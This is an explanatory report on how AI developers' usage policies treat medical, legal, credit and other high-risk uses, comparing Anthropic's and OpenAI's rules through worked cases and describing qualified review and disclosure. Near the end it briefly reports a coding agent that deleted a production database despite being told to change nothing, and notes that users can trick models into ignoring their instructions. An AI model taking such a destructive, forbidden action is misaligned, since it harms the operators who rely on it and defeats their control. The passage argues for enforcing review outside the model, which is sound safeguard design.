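# AI usage policies as safety measures in healthcare, legal advice and other high-risk uses

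## What a usage policy is and whom it binds

A usage policy is a set of binding rules, written by the company that develops an AI model, on what people may use the model for. Many developers call it an acceptable use policy. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and many smaller developers publish one. Some rules prohibit a use outright, such as designing weapons. Others allow a use on conditions, as is often the case for medical diagnosis, legal advice, lending and hiring. A model that helps a doctor draft a letter can also give a patient the wrong dose, so a developer that wants to allow the drafting also has to address dosing advice.

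The rules bind because developers write them into contracts. According to Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a developer can either refer to the policy in the terms of service that a customer accepts or put the restrictions into the copyright licence under which it releases the model. Under the terms of service, a customer who breaks the policy also breaks the contract, and the developer can limit or close the account.

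A usage policy has contractual force, unlike a model card, which is the technical description that a developer publishes alongside a model. A model card may list "out-of-scope" uses, but it is not an enforceable contract, and Klyman notes that licences and terms of service generally do not refer to it. For instance, Microsoft's card for its small model Phi-2 listed production use without prior evaluation as out of scope, but the model's MIT licence did not restrict any uses.

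A model behaviour policy sets rules for what the model itself should say or refuse, whereas a usage policy is addressed to people. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists its usage policy separately from Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have. The two kinds of policy overlap, since a developer can train a model to refuse requests that the usage policy prohibits. People easily confuse them. When OpenAI updated its usage policies in October 2025, a widely shared post wrongly claimed that ChatGPT would stop giving health and legal advice. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that "Model behaviour remains unchanged", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice*.

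Laws apply whether or not anyone has agreed to them. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required AI-generated patient messages with clinical content to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and approved them (see the law firm Baker Donelson's note *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*). A clinic must follow such a law whichever model it uses, and no developer can waive it. OpenAI acknowledges the difference between its rules and the law in its *Usage policies* (2026), which call the rules "no substitute for legal requirements".

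### Who has agreed to what

Suppose a clinic puts a chatbot on its website that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them whether to come in. The clinic has no model of its own, so it pays a developer for access through a programming interface, which sends text from the clinic's software to the model and returns the answer. The clinic is the operator, and the patient typing into the chat window is the end user. The affected individual is the person the advice concerns, who may be someone who hasn't used the chatbot. For example, a mother may type in her son's symptoms, or a nurse may enter what a patient has said over the phone and read the suggestion back.

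Only the clinic has a contract with the developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the clinic to build Claude into a product for its own users if both the clinic and those users follow the usage policy. The clinic must judge where human review of the output is appropriate and tell its users to check factual statements independently. If the clinic or any of its users breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend the clinic's access. The clinic must also defend Anthropic against outside claims over the forbidden use and pay any resulting judgment. The services agreement that OpenAI offered businesses in May 2025 has a similar structure and makes the operator responsible for everything end users do through its application.

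It is less clear whether the policy binds the patient. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that its rules apply to "anyone who submits inputs", including the end users of products built on Claude. But a contract ordinarily binds only those who accept it, and a patient who opens a chat window may have accepted nothing, or only the clinic's own terms. The customer agreement of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, states that an operator's right to offer a product creates no direct contract between xAI and the operator's end users. In practice, the developer's rules affect the patient through the clinic, if the clinic copies them into its own terms or builds its chatbot to follow them.

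The patient also gains few rights from the arrangement. Anthropic requires operators, for the patient's benefit, to have a qualified person review certain kinds of advice and to tell the affected individual that AI was involved. The OpenAI agreement of May 2025, however, expressly denies third parties any right or cause of action. A patient harmed because the clinic broke its promises to OpenAI could not sue under that contract and would need another legal basis.

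### How the terms reach people

A patient who asks ChatGPT directly instead of going to a clinic does have a contract with the developer. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who uses the service agrees to the terms and, through them, to the usage policies. The terms tell users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, which also shifts responsibility onto them. They also forbid using output about a person for medical, legal, credit or employment decisions that could materially affect that person.

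Read literally, that last prohibition is broader than the usage policies that accompany it. The OpenAI policies of November 2026 forbid automating high-stakes actions without human review, which implies that those actions are acceptable with review. They also forbid "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" where the advice requires a licence and no licensed professional is appropriately involved. Tailored advice applies to one person's circumstances, unlike general information. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her own rash is not offering a tool to anyone, so this rule does not seem to apply to her. The general warning about professional advice applies to her instead, but it appears in terms she may never have opened.

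Businesses that connect through the programming interface are subject to several documents. Where these conflict, the May 2025 OpenAI agreement gives priority to the customer's order form, then the service-specific terms, then the agreement itself, and finally the usage policies. A hospital with a negotiated order form could therefore be working under rules that the public cannot see. The agreement also ties each customer to the policies in force when it last signed, ordered or renewed, so two hospitals could use the same model on the same day under different versions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) states that the company's services are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition, but it also contains terms for a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must exercise independent professional judgement when making decisions about a patient.

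Staff are more likely than patients to hear about the policy. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require an organisation that buys Claude for its employees to tell them that the usage policy applies. If the clinic gave the nurse in the example a Claude account, it should have told her so.

Many operators rent models through a cloud company instead of from the developer. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns customers that a model may carry its seller's own licence in addition to Amazon's terms. AWS treats the first use of a third-party model as agreement to that licence, so an engineer at the clinic could bind the clinic to it by running a test. AWS advises organisations that want to read the licence first to block access until they have done so. It also asks customers to describe their intended use in a form, but grants access immediately after they submit it, which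 suggests that nobody reviews the answer beforehand.

The route also affects how much the developer can see. Under its March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, Anthropic received data on the volume of use but not the content of conversations (Anthropic, 2024). Google Cloud now requires customers of two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to share prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

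A clinic could avoid renting a model by downloading an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run it. Any usage policy is usually in the licence, and Klyman points out that the developer has few ways of monitoring use. It is also unclear whether copyright covers machine learning models, and if it does not, the licence may be unenforceable. Klyman still expects most companies to respect a restrictive licence because their lawyers will want to avoid the risk. Some open-weight models have no use restrictions. In 2024 these included Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and xAI's Grok-1.

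### Deliberate misuse and good-faith harm

Usage policies address two very different kinds of harm. In deliberate misuse, someone intends harm or knowingly breaks the rules, such as a fraudster forging medical records or a seller inventing health claims for a worthless product. Good-faith harm comes from wrong or misapplied output that nobody meant to cause harm. For example, a tenant might miss a court deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date, or a patient might stop taking a drug she needed.

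Anthropic mostly puts prohibited uses in one part of its policy and high-risk uses, which it allows only with added safeguards, in another. OpenAI puts its rule on tailored advice in the same list as its prohibitions, between the entries on real-money gambling and unsolicited safety testing.

In medicine and law, good-faith harm is probably a much larger problem than deliberate misuse, though this judgment rests on people's motives, not a count of incidents. Someone asking about chest pain or an eviction notice wants the right answer. Errors occur because the model is mistaken, the person leaves out a fact that a professional would have asked about, or a generally sound answer does not fit an unusual case. A clinic does not want its patients to get bad advice either, but it may skip review to save money. If it knows the policy requires review, this is deliberate misuse, even though it wishes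 nobody harm. If nobody at the clinic has read the policy, it skips review in good faith. Klyman expects some of this "accidental misuse" because people use several models with different policies and cannot keep track of them.

A threat to close accounts may deter a fraudster but has very little effect on a worried patient, who has no reason to think she is doing anything wrong. Klyman similarly argues that holding the user responsible may be workable when someone maliciously spreads self-harm material, but not when a vulnerable person turns to a model for help.

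### From a written rule to a prevented harm

If the clinic's chatbot is about to wrongly tell a patient to stop taking her blood-pressure medicine, several things have to happen in turn for the usage policy to prevent the harm.

1. The policy has to cover the use. Anthropic counts a recommendation to stop a medication as high-risk, but excludes a general explanation of how a treatment works.
2. Someone in a position to act on the rule has to know of it. At the clinic this is more likely to be a manager or an engineer than the patient.
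3. That person has to comply, in this case by arranging for a qualified person to check the advice before the patient sees it. Failing that, the developer has to detect the violation.
4. If the clinic has not complied, a sanction or a block has to follow.
5. The outcome has to change. The reviewer must actually catch the error, or the suspended clinic must refrain from moving the same chatbot to another developer's model.

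A policy that relies on a clinic's compliance prevents a harm only if it covers the use, the clinic knows about it, the clinic follows it, and following it changes the outcome. If each of these four conditions held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the policy would prevent about 41 per cent of the harms it was meant to prevent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why good drafting alone is not enough to make a policy effective.

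Good-faith harm is especially hard to detect. A request for malicious code is visible in the conversation, but it is usually impossible to tell from the conversation whether a nurse read the advice before it went to the patient, because that review takes place in the clinic's own systems after the model has answered. Real-time safeguards, which block or limit an output while the model is in use, avoid part of this problem because they work even when the user has never heard of the policy. However, Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

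### Klyman's survey of 2024

Klyman, a researcher at Stanford and Harvard, examined the first link, coverage, in a survey of 30 developers with usage policies. The survey's main table dates from 18 April 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their policies, so the numbers are out of date.

Klyman started from an existing list of developers and looked for restrictions first in each one's terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, then in any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. He went through every policy line by line and added each distinct prohibited use to a common list. On a second pass he marked which policies listed each use, counting a match only where the wording was nearly identical. The result was a grid of ones and zeros covering 30 developers and 127 distinct restrictions.

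Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, and 26 of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited each. Only 8 policies restricted medical advice. Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI also restricted legal and financial advice. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 restrictions, OpenAI's contained 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained 6.

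Ranking the policies by these totals would be a mistake. All 30 prohibited generating content that breaks the law, and a general clause like this can cover uses that the policy never names. Practising medicine without a licence is illegal in many places, so a policy that doesn't mention medicine could still forbid some medical uses. The totals also depend on drafting style, because a policy that lists scams, phishing and spam separately scores higher than one that covers all three with the word "fraud". And a grid of ones and zeros doesn't show the difference that matters most to a clinic, between a ban on medical advice and a rule that permits it after review by a doctor.

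Klyman also found that developers of open-weight models had more restrictions on average (24.5) than developers that kept their models closed (20). The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, and part of it may come from the standard licences that many open developers reuse, or from the short policies of small closed start-ups. Another possible reason, Klyman suggests, is that open developers lose little by adding rules because they often cannot enforce them against individual users.

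## Which medical, legal and other uses count as high-risk

Anthropic and OpenAI published new versions of their usage policies in October 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's on 20 November. Anthropic defines 11 high-risk areas in detail and lists uses that fall outside them. OpenAI has two short rules, one on professional advice and one on automated actions, and leaves more to judgment and local law.

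Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. These changes still matter to operators because, as Cornelißen (2026) tells German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a customer or a company's own lawyers can now hold a team to requirements that the policy spells out.

### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic's requirements apply when someone uses Claude to provide a "High-risk AI Recommendation", meaning a recommendation in any of the 11 areas. The term covers advice, such as telling a patient to change her medication, and decisions about people, such as refusing a loan. A qualified person must review the output before it takes effect, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved.

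The medical area covers diagnosing a condition and recommending, starting, stopping or adjusting a treatment or medication, including the dose. Anthropic also includes interpreting a person's symptoms or test results for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), diagnosis, advice on a treatment's risks or side effects, or treatment plans. Using software to copy test results from a scanned laboratory report into a spreadsheet serves none of these purposes. Assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition also counts as medical.

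The legal area covers advising an individual on their rights, obligations or liability, advising them on what to do in a specific legal matter, and preparing legal documents for them to sign or file. The word "individual" seems to leave out companies, so advice to a supermarket chain about its leases would fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a sole trader asking about the lease on her shop. The definition applies whether or not the work requires a licence, so an app that drafts someone's will is preparing a legal document even in a country where anyone may sell will-writing services.

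The other nine areas mostly concern decisions by institutions.

| Area | Uses that Anthropic counts as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Finance | Personalised recommendations on specific investments; advice on a person's own taxes; preparing a tax return for them to sign or file |
| Credit | Approving, refusing, reducing or closing a loan or credit line; setting its amount, rate or limit; credit scores used for these decisions |
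| Insurance | Underwriting or pricing a policy; deciding a claim; deciding on coverage, prior authorisation or medical necessity; cancelling or declining to renew a policy |
| Housing | Approving, refusing or ranking rental or purchase applications; ending a tenancy; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening, ranking or rejecting candidates; hiring, promoting or demoting; setting shifts, hours or pay; evaluating, disciplining or dismissing workers |
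| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading exams that determine admission, graduation or a licence, except multiple-choice tests; granting or revoking professional licences; findings of academic misconduct, suspensions and expulsions |
| Healthcare access | Setting triage or waiting-list priority; deciding who is eligible for a treatment or care programme; refusing or ending one |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who is eligible for government benefits or essential services, how much they receive, and when payments or services stop |
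| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding or recommending the outcome of civil, administrative or arbitration cases; determining immigration, asylum or citizenship status |

The last row omits criminal cases because Anthropic prohibits anyone from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, whether to prosecute or what sentence to impose. Courts may still use it for legal research.

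Only the 11 listed areas count as high-risk, which leaves out some dangerous advice. Structural engineering is not listed, for example, though a wrong answer about whether a homeowner can safely knock down a wall could kill someone. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that the new version dropped automatically generated news content from the list. A health article that Claude writes for a general audience therefore no longer needs expert review under the policy. Publishing it could still break Anthropic's separate ban on false or misleading health information, which makes no exception for honest mistakes.

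Anthropic also has requirements for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could injure someone. One of the six categories covers equipment that gives a person a drug or adjusts the dose. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the device must enforce the dose limits independently of the model.

### What falls outside the eleven areas

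Many useful tasks are close to medical or legal advice but are not advice. Anthropic excludes general information from its high-risk uses, such as an explanation of a law or of how a treatment works, as long as the model does not apply it to the individual's circumstances. It also excludes wellness content on subjects such as sleep, stress, nutrition and exercise.

Another exclusion covers explanations of advice, a diagnosis or a decision that a qualified person has already given, provided the explanation adds no new high-risk recommendation. This condition is hard to apply in conversation. Suppose a doctor has told a patient that she has type 2 diabetes, and she asks a hospital's chatbot what the diagnosis means. The chatbot can explain it. If she then mentions that her tablets upset her stomach and asks whether that is normal for someone with her symptoms, the answer may be advice on side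 effects, which requires review. She probably wouldn't notice that her second question is treated differently. The hospital would have to limit the chatbot to general explanations or find a way to detect such questions and pass them to a nurse.

Wellness apps have the same difficulty with mental health. An app that teaches breathing exercises for stress falls outside the requirements. But if a user tells the app that he has not slept for a week and hears voices, almost any specific reply involves some assessment of a mental health condition.

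Internal drafting, research, summarising and analysis are exempt as long as the output is not the final recommendation. Business operations are also exempt if they do not involve advice or decisions about a specific individual. For example, a clinic could use Claude to forecast its number of flu patients in January without having anyone review the forecast.

Anthropic also exempts carrying out a decision a person has already made, and applying a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgment about the individual. A benefits office could have Claude multiply the number of children in a family by a fixed allowance. If the rule depends on whether a parent has made "reasonable efforts" to find work, the model has to exercise judgment, and the exclusion no longer applies. Anthropic describes these exclusions as examples, so an operator could argue that a similar use is also exempt.

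Some decisions are high-risk but do not need human review when the outcome is wholly favourable to the individual. The policy allows this, where the law permits it, for four kinds of decision:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving coverage or prior authorisation for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service or programme
- granting or continuing a public benefit or service.

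An insurer can therefore pay a straightforward claim within seconds and keep its staff for the disputed ones. An approval that is partial, conditional or for a reduced amount does not count as wholly favourable. Approving a loan or hiring someone is not on the list either. Anthropic gives no reason, but a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it, and hiring one applicant usually means turning down others.

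The exception lifts the requirement for review but does not mention Anthropic's own requirement for disclosure. The policy adds only that legal obligations such as disclosure "may still apply", so an insurer may be unsure whether it has to tell a customer that AI approved her claim, though the cautious reading is that it does.

### OpenAI's two rules

OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved in AI tools that give others tailored advice, but only where that advice needs a licence, so the rule's scope varies from place to place. Where anyone may give tax advice for a fee, OpenAI's rule would not require a professional for a tax chatbot, but Anthropic's policy would still require qualified review. Where only a licensed engineer may advise on the homeowner's wall, an app that did so would fall under OpenAI's rule but outside Anthropic's 11 areas.

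OpenAI also prohibits anyone from stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. An app that introduced its chatbot as "Dr Lee, a board-certified dermatologist" would break this rule even if its medical advice were excellent.

The second rule prohibits automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI defines these actions as any step, such as a decision, transaction or submission, that materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests. It names 12 sensitive areas, most of which also appear in Anthropic's policy, including education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, law, medicine and migration. Others, such as critical infrastructure and the safety components of products, have no direct equivalent among Anthropic's 11 areas. OpenAI introduces its list with "such as", so other areas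 could also count.

In 2025 the equivalent rule referred to high-stakes "decisions". The broader word "actions" matters for AI agents because they can send a form or move money on someone's behalf. An agent that submits a family's asylum application without anyone checking it has not decided the application, but a wrong date could still ruin the family's case.

OpenAI requires a licensed professional to be involved in tailored advice, but only a human reviewer, with no specified qualifications, for high-stakes actions. An employer could comply with the wording by having a junior assistant check an automated dismissal, even if the assistant knows little about employment law. Anthropic would require a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the output.

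OpenAI also grants specific partners exceptions to some restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic describes tailored restrictions only for certain government customers. With either company, a private agreement could permit a use that the published policy appears to forbid.

### Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Microsoft

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as collected in November 2025. The researchers listed each clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, and looked for matching clauses in the others. They then added to the list any clauses that only other companies had.

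A study of five AI companies' usage policies found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek had specific clauses against using their models for professional advice without appropriate professional input. Every company except DeepSeek had requirements for high-stakes situations. xAI's consisted of a single clause on automation, which covered credit, education, employment, housing, insurance, legal and medical matters and "other important decisions" about or for people.

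The difference could matter to a small operator choosing a model. Under the DeepSeek terms of November 2025, a tenants' advice site would have needed professional input, but the study found no matching requirement for a lender that automatically refused loans. The lender would still have had to obey the law, which DeepSeek's terms also require. xAI's clause on automation clearly covered the lender's refusals. It covered the tenants' site less clearly, because a tenant who reads the advice still makes her own decision.

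The study is a good starting point but a poor basis for ranking companies. Its overview table has 15 categories, and Anthropic has an entry in all of them, while xAI has 7. Davidson and colleagues drew the categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own terms, so those two companies were likely to do well. Like Klyman's grid, the table marks only whether a company has a rule, and some of its blanks are debatable. For example, it shows no privacy rule for Google, although Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids content that violates other people's privacy.

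Google's policy regulates decisions more than advice. In high-risk domains, it prohibits automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" unless a person supervises them. Google's examples of these domains are employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare. The rule doesn't cover favourable decisions, because the impact has to be detrimental. Google also prohibits misleading claims of expertise in health, finance, government services or the law, but only if they are meant to deceive. OpenAI's rule on credentials doesn't require intent to deceive. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

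Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) set a much stricter rule on medicine for operators who build on Gemini models. It barred them from using the service in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees. Google kept this ban in a later version of the terms. Davidson and colleagues group the Gemini terms with other companies' rules on professional advice, but the medical ban makes no exception for advice that a doctor has checked, so under its wording a hospital could not use the API even to draft patient advice for a doctor to approve.

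Google has nevertheless moved into healthcare with its own products. *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork* (Tate, 2026) reports that the company put Gemini for healthcare into preview in November 2026 with several large partners. Paperwork isn't necessarily medical advice, so the product need not conflict with the ban, but a hospital's terms might be quite different depending on which Google service it bought.

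Google's separate policy for its health models, the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, lists automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being, with no mention of human supervision. It lists them under a heading about content intended to misinform or mislead, so a developer could read it as a ban on all automated decisions in healthcare, or only on deceptive ones.

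In its general terms of May 2026, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), Google warns ordinary users not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. It describes any such content as "for informational purposes only". Like OpenAI's similar warning, this one doesn't require anyone to check the answer.

Davidson and colleagues did not examine Meta or Microsoft. Klyman found restrictions on medical and legal advice in Meta's policy in 2024, but the policy may have changed since. The permissive licence of Microsoft's Phi-2 is weak evidence of the terms Microsoft sets for businesses that rent models from its cloud service.

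### Tests that decide borderline cases

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish general information from tailored advice. "Tenants in this city must receive 30 days' notice" is information, while "Your landlord gave you ten days, so your notice is invalid" is advice because it applies the rule to one person's facts. A tenant could easily apply the rule herself without anyone breaking the policy, but she could be wrong if her tenancy falls under an exception she doesn't know about. Limiting a chatbot to general information prevents some of the model's errors, but not the mistakes people make when they apply that information themselves.

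It also matters whether people are seeking advice for themselves or giving it to others. OpenAI's rule on tailored advice applies only to tools that advise others. Anthropic's policy is unclear on this point.

The distinction between consumer products and internal ones has become less important. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described its requirements as applying to consumer-facing uses, but the current policy has no such limit. For example, its list of high-risk uses includes ranking job candidates, even when an employer does this with internal software that the applicants may never see. The policy does exempt internal work that feeds into a recommendation but isn't the recommendation itself. OpenAI has no general exemption for internal tools.

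Finally, the policies differ in how they treat advice and decisions. A person can ignore advice or get a second opinion, but a decision takes effect whether or not she agrees. Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer for both, while OpenAI requires a licensed professional for certain advice and any human for high-stakes actions. The companies may therefore disagree about software that only makes suggestions. If a program ranks 200 job applicants and a manager reads the top ten, the manager has chosen whom to interview, which may satisfy OpenAI's policy. Under Anthropic's policy, the ranking is itself a high-risk recommendation, and the 190 applicants whom the manager never looked at have a good argument that nobody meaningfully reviewed their rankings.

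### Five cases from clinics, law firms and insurers

Suppose an app monitors a patient's blood pressure and changes the dose of her medication. If it tells her to take two tablets instead of one, this counts as adjusting a medication under Anthropic's medical definition, and a qualified person must review the change first. OpenAI would probably require a licensed professional, because the app gives her tailored medical advice. If the app controls a pump that delivers the drug, Anthropic's rules for physical equipment apply unless a qualified person approves each change. OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions would also require human review.

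The answer is less certain if her doctor has set a fixed schedule and the app only looks up the dose for each reading. Anthropic exempts fixed rules from its requirements on recommendations, but not from its requirements on equipment. A pump that followed the doctor's schedule would still need a dose limit independent of the model and a person who could stop it. OpenAI has no written exemption for fixed schedules, although the operator could argue that the doctor who set the schedule was the licensed professional involved.

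If an associate at a law firm asks Claude to research a client's position and draft a memo for a partner, Anthropic's high-risk requirements don't apply, because its policy exempts internal drafting and research. Neither of OpenAI's rules applies either, because the associate is not offering anyone an AI tool or automating an action. But Anthropic's exemption ends if the partner forwards the memo to the client unaltered, because the memo is then the advice that the firm delivers. The partner is qualified to review it, but the policy requires her to actually do so and to tell the client that AI helped produce it. If she uses the memo only as background and writes her own advice, it is unclear whether she has to tell the client, since the policy requires disclosure only for advice "based on" a high-risk recommendation and the memo was arguably never one.

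A website that explains tenants' rights in general terms is outside the main requirements of both policies. If it uses a chatbot built on Claude, it must still tell visitors that they are talking to an AI, because Anthropic requires this of every consumer-facing chatbot. But visitors ask about their own situations. For example, a tenant might write that their boiler has been broken since October and ask whether they can stop paying rent. The site can respond with the general law on repairs or have a qualified person answer. A plain "yes" would be legal advice under Anthropic's definition, so giving it without review would break Anthropic's rule. It would also break OpenAI's rule if the advice requires a licence where the tenant lives.

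Next, the same site offers to prepare the tenant's defence against eviction. Anthropic's policy clearly covers this, because its definition of legal use includes documents for a person to sign or file. A qualified person must review the defence before the tenant receives it, and must hold a licence if local law requires one for this work. The tenant's own check is not enough unless she is qualified.

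OpenAI's answer depends on how the site works. If it chooses which legal arguments to raise, it is probably giving tailored advice, which in many places requires a licensed professional. If it only copies her name, address and answers into the court's standard form, it may not be giving advice at all. Automatic submission to the court would fall under the rule on high-stakes actions, but that rule requires only human review, which the tenant could arguably provide by reading the form before it is sent. She could catch a misspelt name that way, but without legal training she probably wouldn't notice that a defence was missing.

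In the last of these cases, a doctor orders 12 sessions of physiotherapy and an insurer's system approves 8. Insurers are a market for this kind of software. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic promoted the review of prior authorisations as a use of Claude for Healthcare, which it announced in January 2026. They see a tension between promoting such uses and classing them as high-risk, but Anthropic's policy allows high-risk uses with safeguards, so the company can sell the product without contradicting its own rules.

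Anthropic does not count a partial approval as wholly favourable, so a qualified person must review the decision before the insurer acts on it. If the system had approved all 12 sessions, Anthropic would not have required a review. OpenAI has no written exception for favourable decisions. It requires human review of any automated coverage decision that materially affects the patient's access to care, and a full approval affects her access as surely as a refusal does. An insurer that read this rule literally would have staff check every approval, which would delay treatment that nobody wants to refuse. The insurer could argue that the rule exists to protect patients and that a full approval does them no harm, but the wording does not establish this.

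### People asking for themselves

Whether a use counts as high-risk is least clear when people ask an AI about their own test results, which is one of the most common uses. For example, a woman might receive her blood test results by email before her doctor has looked at them, paste them into Claude and ask whether anything is wrong.

Suppose a woman with no diagnosis asks Claude what her blood test results, including ferritin, mean for her. She has agreed to the usage policy because Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate it. If Claude only explains what ferritin is and what range laboratories consider normal, it gives her general information. If her doctor had already told her that she was anaemic, Claude could explain the diagnosis. But answering her question would mean interpreting an individual's test results to suggest a diagnosis. The medical definition of high-risk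 use includes this, and none of the listed exclusions clearly applies.

Taken literally, Anthropic's requirements would then apply to her. They cover "anyone who uses our products" to make a high-risk recommendation, and a qualified person has to review the recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. She is that individual, and she sees the answer as Claude writes it, so she can comply only by not asking.

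Another, more plausible reading is that the policy applies only when one party advises another. It refers to "providing" recommendations and "delivering" advice, and it requires that the recipient be told AI was involved, which would be pointless for someone who typed the question into Claude herself. According to Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, people can also connect their health apps to Claude and discuss their own data. It would be strange for Anthropic to offer this while forbidding most of the questions they are likely to ask. Still, Anthropic could have settled the matter by adding another exclusion, for personal use, but it did not.

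Even the more plausible reading is awkward within families. If the woman pastes in her adult son's results and phones him with Claude's interpretation, she is delivering advice to an individual who might rely on it, so under the policy's wording she should have someone qualified review it first. It seems very unlikely that Anthropic intended this.

OpenAI's current rule on tailored advice is clearer because it covers only tools that advise others. The 2025 version prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without specifying who would receive the advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* described that restriction as one that users had to follow and as a way of shifting liability onto them.

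OpenAI's other documents leave some doubt. Its terms of use ban basing medical decisions on output about a person, with no exception for decisions about oneself. Davidson and colleagues also found the service terms, which say that diagnosis and treatment are not intended uses, hard to reconcile with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. At the launch, OpenAI estimated that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

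The rule on high-stakes actions could also apply when people act for themselves, because it refers to "a person's" rights and safety, not another person's. If the woman told an AI agent to cancel her repeat prescription whenever her results looked normal, the agent would take a medical action that affects her safety. She could comply by checking each cancellation herself, because OpenAI does not require the reviewer to have medical training.

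Both policies probably leave out people who ask on their own behalf. If so, a large share of medical and legal questions fall outside the rules on professional review. A nurse at a clinic might notice that a chatbot had misread a potassium level, but a woman asking Claude at home on a Friday evening has only its answer and her own judgment to decide whether to wait until Monday.

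## Review by a qualified person and disclosure of AI use

Anthropic's two safeguards, qualified review and disclosure, apply when a clinic, law firm or insurer uses a model's output to advise someone or make a decision about them. OpenAI's rules on professional and human involvement are shorter, so Anthropic's wording is the better guide to what review involves.

### What Anthropic demands

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in the relevant field. The reviewer also needs a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. Where the law lets anyone advise on housing benefit, an adviser with ten years' experience but no formal qualification could review a letter about it. A licensed dermatologist, however, may not be qualified to check advice on a heart drug.

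The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the output and have the authority to change it. Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", but a nurse who can't see the patient's record, or who can only press "approve", would struggle to meet the standard. Reviewers also need enough time. If a nurse has 200 messages to check in a shift, spending three minutes on each would take ten hours. A clinic that sets aside one hour for the job allows 18 seconds per message.

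A qualified person must review the advice before anyone delivers it to a person who might rely on it or uses the output to carry out a decision. Checking yesterday's conversations each morning doesn't comply. The requirement removes much of the appeal of a medical chatbot, which is that it answers at any hour, and gives clinics a reason to limit their chatbots to general information.

Under the policy, the reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness of what the individual receives. For example, a nurse who approves a wrong dose is responsible for the error even if the model wrote it.

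The operator must clearly tell the individual that AI was used to produce the advice or decision, but doesn't have to name Anthropic or the model. This duty applies even if a licensed nurse reviews the output, although such a review would remove the need for a disclaimer under California's law on AI-generated patient messages. Anthropic doesn't require the operator to say whether a person checked the output, how often the system is wrong or how to challenge a decision. The separate notice that consumer chatbots must give can appear at the start of each session or in the product's interface.

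### Building the review step

A clinic that wants nurses to check its chatbot's advice could write an instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each conversation. The instruction might be to give no dosing advice until a nurse has approved it. The clinic could instead build its software so that no message can reach a patient without a nurse's approval.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the first approach "Pretty Please" enforcement. The model may well follow the instruction, but nothing guarantees that it will. Models make unpredictable errors even when nobody attacks them, and users can trick them into ignoring their instructions. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Access controls outside the model could have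 blocked the deletion.

The second approach comes from conventional computer security. One component intercepts every attempted action and another checks it against the rules, which engineers store separately so that they can update them without rewriting the application. At the clinic, it could work like this:

1. The model writes its reply into a queue and has no means of sending anything to the patient.
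2. A nurse opens the draft beside the patient's question and medical record, then approves, edits or rejects it.
3. The software records her name and the exact text she approved.
4. The messaging service sends only text that matches an approval. If someone edits the message afterwards, it needs a new one.

If a patient's prompts cause the model to make up a dose, the draft is still held until a qualified person reviews it. The clinic also gets a record of its reviews, which the developer usually can't see.

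The software can record only that a nurse pressed a button, not whether she read the message. A clinic that wants nurses to review only high-risk messages also has no exact test to separate medical advice from general information. Baracaldo recommends deterministic controls for precise rules and accepts less reliable methods, such as a trained classifier, for vague ones. A classifier would let some advice through unreviewed. Sending every message to a nurse avoids this but takes more of her time.

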